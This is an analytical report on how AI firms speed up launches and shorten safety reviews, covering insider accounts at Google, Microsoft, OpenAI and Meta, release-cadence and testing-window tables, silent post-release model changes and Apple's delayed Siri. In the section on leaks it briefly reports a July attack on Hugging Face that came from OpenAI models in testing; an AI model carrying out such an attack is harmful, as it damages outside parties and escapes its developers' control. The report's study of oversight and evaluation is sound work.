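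Other employees thought that Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. The documents don't establish who was right, but they leave little doubt that Google was in a hurry. A Google employee who worked on AI rather than ethics told Fortune (2023) in February that the company had accelerated its AI timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

### Microsoft's warnings before the Bing chatbot

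Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees had already written that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some staff argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes makes up details. Ethics specialists on the project also asked what data OpenAI had used to develop the technology and got no answer, according to three people involved.

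Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The New York Times reported that Microsoft had broken up one of its largest ethics teams the previous October and moved most of the members to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. The Times described no formal recommendation to block the chatbot like the one against Bard, and it did not name an executive who chose the launch date.

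Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people did have access to the training data. She said that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce or follow its AI policies.

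In a March 2023 email, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. The email was written too late to explain the February launch, but it is good evidence that a senior manager saw a few weeks' delay as a serious threat.

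### Testimony about OpenAI's safety board

At the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that GPT-4 had reached users in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. The board's job was to check new models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the Indian release as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023. Under cross-examination, Campbell said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's xAI.

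Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a later incident in a video deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. TokenFeed, a secondary source, adds that Murati checked with the general counsel and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

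Named people gave this evidence under oath, which makes it stronger than most leaks. But lawyers chose the questions to help win a case, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". The jury sided with OpenAI, but Musk's case was about the company's shift toward profit, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati about the review.

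### A week to test GPT-4o, and days for o3

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, and the safety team compressed its tests into one week to meet it, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks. Three people gave this account to The Washington Post for a July 2024 article, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

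A member of the testing team, also anonymous, defended the work. The team had rehearsed for weeks so it could start as soon as the model arrived, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. The team member said one week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

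In April the same person had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was a sensible precaution, but it meant a bad result would change which version OpenAI launched in May, not the date. The plan also depended on a week being long enough to notice the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety and promised to allow more time in future.

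In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting just days to assess OpenAI's models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper contrasted the days allowed for o3, a forthcoming reasoning model, with six months for GPT-4. Sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, but no one is identified in the published summaries as having set the shorter schedule. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 a few months before, which is consistent with this account.

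The complaints also covered how the models were tested. Some tests require further training a model on specialised data to see how much it could help with, say, making a biological weapon. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The company also tested versions still in development, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that those versions were nearly identical to the ones it released, and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

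### OpenAI's "code red" before GPT-5.2

On December 1, 2025, three years after ChatGPT prompted a "code red" at Google, Altman declared one at OpenAI. Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro. In a memo, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations, Fortune (2025) reported.

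A journalist at The Verge heard that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December, but had moved the date up because of competition and was aiming for December 9, according to an extract in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. OpenAI released it on December 11.

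Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that those tests must have begun before Altman's memo.

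These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have spent months building GPT-5.2 and still moved its launch up by a week or two because of Gemini 3. The company could also have chosen the new date before Altman declared the emergency, since the memo already promised a model for the following week. If the original plan was for December, the launch moved up by three weeks at most. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which does not imply that it was unsafe. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 generally matched or beat its predecessor on the company's safety tests, improving particularly on self-harm and mental health.

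Companies can also delay a launch. In June 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the federal government had asked for a staggered release. In a memo that The Information described, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman presented the limited launch as the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

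### Meta's automated risk reviews

For *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) obtained internal documents about Meta's review process for all its products, from Instagram features to AI safety, rather than for one AI launch. For years, human reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach Meta's billions of users. In 2025 the company began replacing most of those reviews with an automated system, which it planned to use for up to 90% of risk assessments.

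Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People now review a project only if it involves a new kind of risk or the team asks them to. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams".

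Critics inside and outside the company objected mainly to that transfer of power. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing the company judges them on. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so the people who benefit from a faster launch also assess its risks. Krieger added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

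Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the system's decisions. But according to the documents, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Its European headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU, where the law is stricter. Nobody in this account describes a harmful product that a human reviewer would have stopped, so the account is evidence of weaker checks but not yet of worse results.

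### The methods that shorten review

Several methods recur in these accounts, though some have better support than others.

| Method | How it saves time | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration | Moves staff to one product and makes its release the priority | Google, 2022; OpenAI, 2025 |
| Fixed date | Leaves testers only the days that remain | GPT-4o; also Google's plans for its 2023 conference |
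| Faster or delegated review | Gives reviewers less time, or passes their work to software or product teams | Google's Green Lane; Meta's questionnaire; tests of GPT-4o and o3 |
| "Experimental" label | Lowers expectations and weakens reviewers' say over the launch | Bard |
| Greater risk tolerance | Lets a product launch with faults that would once have delayed it | Google, 2022–23 |
| Skipping the review | Puts the product into use before reviewers approve it | GPT-4 in India; disputed attempt with GPT-4 Turbo |

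Google used the first five together, which is partly why its case is so well known. The evidence for the "experimental" label and for a deliberate change in risk tolerance comes almost entirely from Google, so it doesn't show that either is an industry-wide habit. The evidence for faster review is much stronger, with documents or insider accounts from three firms.

An emergency declaration speeds up only some projects. Altman's code red memo delayed advertising and agents, and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, defended it in Fortune (2025) as a way to force focus. Such a declaration becomes a safety problem if reviewers also feel that they must not delay launches, as some at Google said they did.

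Of the ways a firm can weaken safety testing, fixing a launch date may be the hardest for outsiders to detect. If the model arrives late, the tests get shorter without anyone formally deciding to shorten them. The manager who set the date need not have mentioned safety at all, whereas one who lowers a safety threshold has to tell someone and may leave a slide or an email behind.

### The reasons leaders gave

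*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Some at Google also wanted to release new technology to the public as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. OpenAI makes the same argument for iterative deployment. The argument is strongest for small launches that a firm can reverse. Google and Microsoft both limited their first releases.

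However, this is a reason to launch a product whose faults are still unknown. Google's testers had already found that Bard gave dangerous advice about flying and scuba diving. The company needed time to fix those faults, or evidence that its safeguards made them rare, rather than help from the public in finding them.

Fear of irrelevance was just as important. ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business. By April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices. OpenAI had a similar worry in December 2025, when it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing subscriptions to satisfy investors. A firm that loses its customers also loses the income that pays for its research, including safety research, and a cautious firm has little influence if everyone uses a rival's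 product.

But events since Schillace's email have weakened the idea that whoever starts first wins. Google released its chatbot months after OpenAI did, yet in 2025 Google's model caused an emergency at OpenAI. Google had the money and customers to catch up, and a start-up might not have survived the same delay. For the largest firms, at least, a delay of a few weeks seems to matter less than their executives feared in 2023.

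Better automated testing is the strongest argument for short reviews, because the length of a review alone is a poor measure of how careful it is. Software can run thousands of test questions overnight, which can free people to study difficult cases. Meta said language models already outperformed people in some areas of content policy. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that companies wanting both speed and quality will need to use more AI in their reviews and have people check the results.

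The argument holds for tests that a firm already knows how to write. It is weaker for the slow work of finding new dangers or training a model on specialised data to see how it could be misused. OpenAI could have answered many of its critics in 2025 by publishing results from such tests on its newest models, but its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

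### How far leaks can be trusted

Employees are most likely to contact a reporter after losing an argument. A reviewer who persuades a product team to fix a fault before launch has no scandal to report, and a cancelled launch usually stays secret. Meena is a rare exception, though the public learned about the risk decision only from later reporting. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews in one year, while the leaks and testimony from all these firms describe only a handful of launches. These accounts are good evidence that leaders sometimes put a date ahead of a warning, but they cannot show how often this happens.

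Most of the sources are also anonymous, and some had lost their jobs or influence. They may still be right, and the companies had their own reasons to play down the complaints. The most reliable facts are those both sides accept. OpenAI's own tester agreed that the GPT-4o schedule was squeezed, Gennai agreed that she had edited the Bard assessment, and Meta agreed that it was automating reviews. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the remaining checks were good enough.

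Named critics have become more common in 2026, but they often say little about particular launches. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Bonta's statement is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the attack came from models in testing, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI sets launch dates.

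It can be hard to establish even who does the checking. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Insiders may now be less willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information and wrote that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. If the three researchers are right about their former colleagues'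 fear, fewer leaks from OpenAI in the coming months would not mean that its staff have fewer objections.

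## Release and testing records: how fast firms ship and how long they check

Public release dates and system cards cover far more launches than leaks do, so they better show whether firms in general have sped up and whether testing time has shrunk. Release dates are easy to misread, however, and firms publish few testing times, which matter more.

### How to count releases

The simplest measure of release cadence is the number of days in a period divided by the number of releases. This figure can differ greatly between one firm and a whole industry. Suppose five firms each release a model every 60 days. Together they average one release every 12 days. If a sixth firm starts releasing at the same pace, the average gap falls to 10 days, so releases come 20% more often although no firm has sped up.

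The total also depends on what counts as a release. If each launch date counts as one, a firm can double its apparent pace by spreading the same models over twice as many dates. OpenAI released the small versions of GPT-5.4 twelve days after the main model, which makes two releases, but it launched three GPT-5.6 models on one day in July 2026, which makes one.

The counts below come from a table published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The table lists model release dates through August 13, 2026, and each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Models that a firm released on the same date count as one release, and both flagship models and small versions are included. The last two columns count only releases that beat the firm's previous best score. Each year runs from August 14 to August 13.

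| Firm | Releases, 2024–25 | Average gap | Releases, 2025–26 | Average gap | New bests, 2024–25 | New bests, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 37 days | 9 | 41 days | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 91 days | 10 | 37 days | 4 | 6 |
| Google | 11 | 33 days | 9 | 41 days | 5 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 91 days | 3 | 122 days | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 91 days | 5 | 73 days | 3 | 3 |
| All five pooled | 33 | 11 days | 36 | 10 days | 19 | 20 |

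Anthropic is the only firm that clearly sped up in the second year. The other four firms together made 29 releases in the first year and 26 in the second. Across the industry, the pace of releases that set a new best hardly changed.

By the same rule, OpenAI had six releases and Google five between August 2023 and August 2024. Both released many more the following year, then roughly held that pace. Some of the increase may come from gaps in the older data, because the table leaves out models with no score on the index.

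The table is little help with the other large firms. It lists four release dates for Microsoft (the last in December 2024), one for Amazon and none for Apple. It also excludes AI features that firms add to existing products, through which Microsoft reaches many of its users.

Release dates are also weak evidence that firms time launches to respond to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day twice in these two years, on August 5, 2025, and February 5, 2026. But if each firm had picked its weekdays at random, the chance of two or more shared dates would have been about one in eleven. The insiders' accounts are better evidence of this.

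### Ability gained per release

A firm can release models more often by improving each one less, and the index provides a rough check for this. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

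At 14 points a year, a firm that keeps up with the frontier and releases every 60 days gains about 2.3 points per release. In the example with five staggered firms, the best score rises by about half a point between one firm's release and the next firm's.

Anthropic went from four releases a year to ten, but its average gain per release halved, from 3.6 points to 1.8. Its best score rose by 14 points in the first year and 18 in the second. Meta, by contrast, has no releases in the table between April 2025 and April 2026, then gained 22 points in three releases. That was the largest rise of the five firms, though Meta also started furthest behind.

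Improvements this small are hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.8 points higher on the index than Opus 4.7, which came out 42 days earlier, but each score has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. The index is more useful for measuring a year's progress than for judging whether a single launch was worthwhile.

Releasing models more often can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose ability inside the laboratories rises steadily by 14 points a year, and each new model matches that ability on the day it comes out. If a new model appears every 90 days, the best public model is on average 45 days old and 1.7 points behind the laboratories. If one appears every 30 days, it is on average 15 days old and 0.6 points behind. While the industry moves from the slower schedule to the faster one, public scores therefore rise about one point more than ability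 inside the laboratories does.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this problem by preparing the data in four ways:

- using only models that beat every earlier model when they came out;
- using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants;
- using the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a better model arrives;
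- drawing a straight line between one record and the next, so that the number of releases does not affect the apparent speed.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, and a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models best explained the change. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers automatically. The speed-up therefore seems real in those fields, and more frequent releases did not create it, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

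### Launches that reach Europe late or never

Launch dates usually refer to the United States, and customers elsewhere sometimes wait longer. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, measures how often this happens. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and the UK with the US release, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

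The four firms delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others appear to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The published summary does not classify the remaining three. The 68 seem to count the two markets separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.

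Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly the rules on training with personal data, and it seemed to hold back image, audio and video features more than text. The UK and the EU have similar laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but their data could show little about its effect. The act's rules for general-purpose models came into force only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the data end.

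Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the firms did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, though they limited some models to selected partners. GovAI suggests that the firms may have become better at compliance and more eager to sell everywhere, and that regulators may have made the rules clearer. It now thinks that US national-security controls, which temporarily took Anthropic's best models off the market, may be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

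The causes of delays are the least certain part of this study. Firms rarely publish their internal reasons, and blaming a regulator makes them look better than admitting that a product was not ready. Even in a clear case, the cause can be hard to identify. European developers could use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans, so the delay in Europe probably had more to do with the consumer app than with the model.

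John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study measures only the length of the delays, not whether a firm used the extra 71 days to fix anything that mattered to users. Because the US is the baseline, it also misses any model that a firm delayed everywhere. It does show that data-protection rules did not force a permanent choice between fast releases and the European market, since delays fell to zero in 2026 while the four firms were releasing models far more often than in 2023.

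### How long outside evaluators get

Testing windows are more direct evidence of how much a firm checks its models than release cadence is, because a firm can test several models at once. The table below uses the 13 entries in miclchen's list, which ends in April 2026. The list is AI-assisted, and its individual entries are less reliable than the overall picture. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. UK AISI and US CAISI are the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

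| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not given |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini and o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
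| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks by METR's account; 15 days in the system card |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
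| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The recorded testing times fall from months to days, but they are not directly comparable because the early entries describe a different kind of work. The experts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o explored changing versions of the models over a long period, while most later entries describe a fixed set of tests on one or two versions. The red-teamers on GPT-4o continued until late June, more than a month after its launch. Their long access is compatible with the insiders' complaint that OpenAI squeezed its own final tests of GPT-4o into a week.

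Following one evaluator over time gives a fairer comparison. METR's testing windows grew from about a week for the models of late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. These records show that windows have usually been short and that Anthropic's were shortest when it was releasing fastest, but they do not show a steady decline since 2024.

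Almost all recent testing windows fall below the EU code's benchmark of 20 business days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5's window came closest to the benchmark. METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, exactly four weeks before launch, but shared its preliminary results on August 1, after about 16 business days.

Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before launch, and had even less time to test it. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take significant time.

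The combined release rate is the relevant one for evaluators who work with several firms. The five firms made 36 releases in the year to August 2026. If evaluators had 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, to test each one, they would have an average of nearly three models in testing at any time. If they limited full tests to the 20 releases that set a new best for the firm, they would still average about one and a half. More firms at the frontier can strain evaluators even if no firm releases models faster.

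### Why missing windows make trends unreliable

The 13 entries are a small part of the record. Over the same period, Epoch AI's table has 64 release dates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also has 15 for Meta and xAI combined, but neither firm has an entry in miclchen's list, so the list does not show whether outsiders tested their models or for how long.

Firms and evaluators both have reasons to disclose testing windows selectively, so an average of the disclosed windows may be misleading. A firm may prefer to publish a long window, while an evaluator may mention a short one to explain why its results are tentative. For example, if half of all windows last one week and half last three, the true average is two weeks every year. If everyone discloses in the first year but only evaluators with short windows do so in the second, the published average falls to one week, even though the windows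 themselves haven't changed. If firms instead disclose only their long windows in the second year, the average rises to three weeks.

Contracts can also give a firm some control over whether the public learns that a testing window was short. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, along with the results of work on unreleased models. OpenAI has approved detailed reports from METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, so assessors can still publish some findings. The company also pays assessors, but no payment depends on the results.

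The published figures also use different units. METR reports weeks of work, while UK AISI's three days are working days. Access that starts seven days before launch allows less than seven days of testing, because the firm needs the results before it launches.

### Time to consider the results

Testing is of little use if nobody has time to act on the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under one criterion, a report should state how long the relevant people, usually the firm's safety team, had to interpret the results and communicate their conclusions before deployment.

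To meet the minimum, a firm must say something about this time. For full credit, it must give a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of days. In the standard's hypothetical example, a firm finishes its tests on December 23, gives the testing team from January 1 to 15 to discuss the results and recommend what to do, and deploys the model on January 25. McCaslin and colleagues consider a few hours or days a sign of hurried risk management, and cite press reports of periods that short.

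The dates in miclchen's list give a rough estimate of how long OpenAI had to consider test results before a few launches. METR ended its evaluations of the o1 models on September 9, 2024, three days before their release. It shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before launch. OpenAI also had to make any fixes and prepare for launch in these periods, so it probably had less time to consider the results.

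The standard measures how well a firm reports its tests, not how good they are, so a firm that disclosed giving its team only four hours to test would earn full credit on this criterion. The criterion could still discourage rushing, since few firms would want to publish such a short testing time, and it would let outsiders compare launches without relying on leaks.

### Release stages and late system cards

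Firms say little about how long they use a model internally before they release it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information, and seven disclosed the stages of their releases. Google, for example, said it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, then to a small group of users, and may add countries and languages in phases. Microsoft and Apple declined to take part in the index.

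Counting from the date outsiders first received a version gives a rough minimum for how long a testable model existed before its public release. By miclchen's dates, this was at least 28 days for GPT-5, 21 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. A firm's own staff could have been using an earlier version for much longer, so these figures cannot show whether the lag between internal and public deployment is growing.

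Only four of the 13 developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. British lawmakers questioned whether the company was keeping its public commitments to release such documents. The delay meant that customers and outside researchers had to decide whether to trust the model without seeing the test results, though it does not prove that Google skipped any tests.

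A late model card matters more when a firm releases new versions quickly. Epoch AI's table dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, 2025, and updated versions to May 6 and June 5. With about a month between versions, a card published several weeks late describes a model that the firm is about to replace.

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model released in April 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that it did publish a model card comparing Llama 4's safety with that of an earlier Llama. A firm can therefore look more or less open depending on which documents are counted.

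### Models that change after release

Firms can change a model after launch without renaming it. They may retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it affects users and the firm does not disclose it with a version and a date. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well outsiders can track such changes.

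All nine companies offered versioned model names, and eight kept a public log of changes. But the logs covered launches and prices much better than changes in how existing models behave. Only two flagged changes relevant to safety. OpenAI scored 62%, Anthropic 54%, Google 49%, xAI 41% and Meta 22%.

The records were weakest at connecting the published tests to the model that customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its programming interface offers dated versions such as the one from August 7, 2025. The card does not specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to making this connection because it named the fixed version it had tested, but some of its results were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were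 using was the one in the safety document. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

The model name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of different DeepSeek models over 19 months and ten documented releases. DeepSeek recorded these changes publicly, but a customer who looked only at the name would have missed them.

These results cover only what companies disclose. Abraham and Bucknall could not see inside the companies, so they cannot tell how often firms make unannounced changes or whether those changes do harm. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The gap in disclosure still matters for both measures of speed, because counts of releases miss unannounced changes, and a careful test before launch offers less assurance if the firm can alter the model the following week.

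Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the version is the same. Outsiders also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way, including Cohere, which had the highest percentage score.

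### Whether automation makes up for short windows

In 2025, OpenAI defended its short tests by pointing to automation, which lets evaluators do more per day. How much automation helps depends on which part of the work it speeds up. In a hypothetical 20-day evaluation, 12 days go on running tests and 8 on designing them and interpreting the results. If software makes the running ten times faster, the evaluation takes 9.2 days, which is much shorter but still more than a week. Apollo Research's problem with Claude Opus 4.6 was in the design work, because it lacked time to develop experiments.

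Wan and colleagues tried something similar by having an AI agent search for information about six companies alongside the human team. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 of the 100 questions per company and missed information on 8. It saved a lot of searching, but experts still had to check whether what it found was relevant. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a different task from searching documents, but the division of labour is probably similar.

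Firms can also save outsiders' time by asking them to review a test instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. Because few outside groups have the equipment to do this, OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors and changed the final process in response to their advice. This used scarce expertise well, but it still took several weeks, and the reviewers depended on the company's own experiments.

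To find out whether automation really makes up for shorter windows, outsiders would need a dated record for each release. It would have to include:

- when staff began using the model internally, and when the firm released it;
- when each evaluator received and lost access, and to which exact version;
- how many test runs and hours of expert work the evaluation took;
- when the decision-makers received the results, and when they approved the launch;
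- which serious faults came to light after launch, and which later changes the firm made.

With enough releases, researchers could then check whether models with short, heavily automated tests have more serious faults than models with longer ones. They would have to allow for differences in the models' ability and number of users, because people are more likely to find faults in a widely used model. A controlled trial would be more convincing. A firm could plant known faults in a model, give some evaluators one week and others four, with the same automated tools, and count how many faults each group finds. If the one-week groups found nearly as many, firms would have a much stronger case for short testing periods.

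## Launches compared with what was promised

To judge whether a company is really deploying AI quickly, outsiders have to compare each launch with the promise that came before it. Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, in June 2024 but didn't release it to customers until September 2026. A list of release dates would include only the 2026 launch, so readers couldn't tell that Apple had missed its own plan.

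### A ladder of six rungs and a measure of lateness

Six rungs separate a firm's announcement from a lasting product:

1. Announced: the firm describes the product in public.
2. Demonstrated: outsiders see it working or try it themselves. A film made by the firm doesn't count.
3. In preview: some customers use it, or everyone uses it under a beta or experimental label.
4. Generally available: all the intended customers can use it without such a label.
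5. Doing what was promised: independent users find that it performs the tasks in the announcement.
6. Still offered a year later: the firm has not withdrawn it or quietly dropped the main feature.

Slippage measures how late a product is compared with the time the firm gave itself:

slippage = days late ÷ days originally allowed

If a firm promises a product in 100 days and takes 150, its slippage is 0.5. Zero means on time, and a negative number means early. Where a promise is vague, the fairest deadline is the last day that fits its wording. The calculation has to use the original promise even if the firm later revises it, because otherwise the firm could erase any delay by announcing a new date.

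### Apple's personal Siri

Apple (2024) presented the new Siri on June 10, 2024, as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. Siri would search a user's messages and emails for answers, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple said further features would arrive over the next year, which gave it until June 10, 2025.

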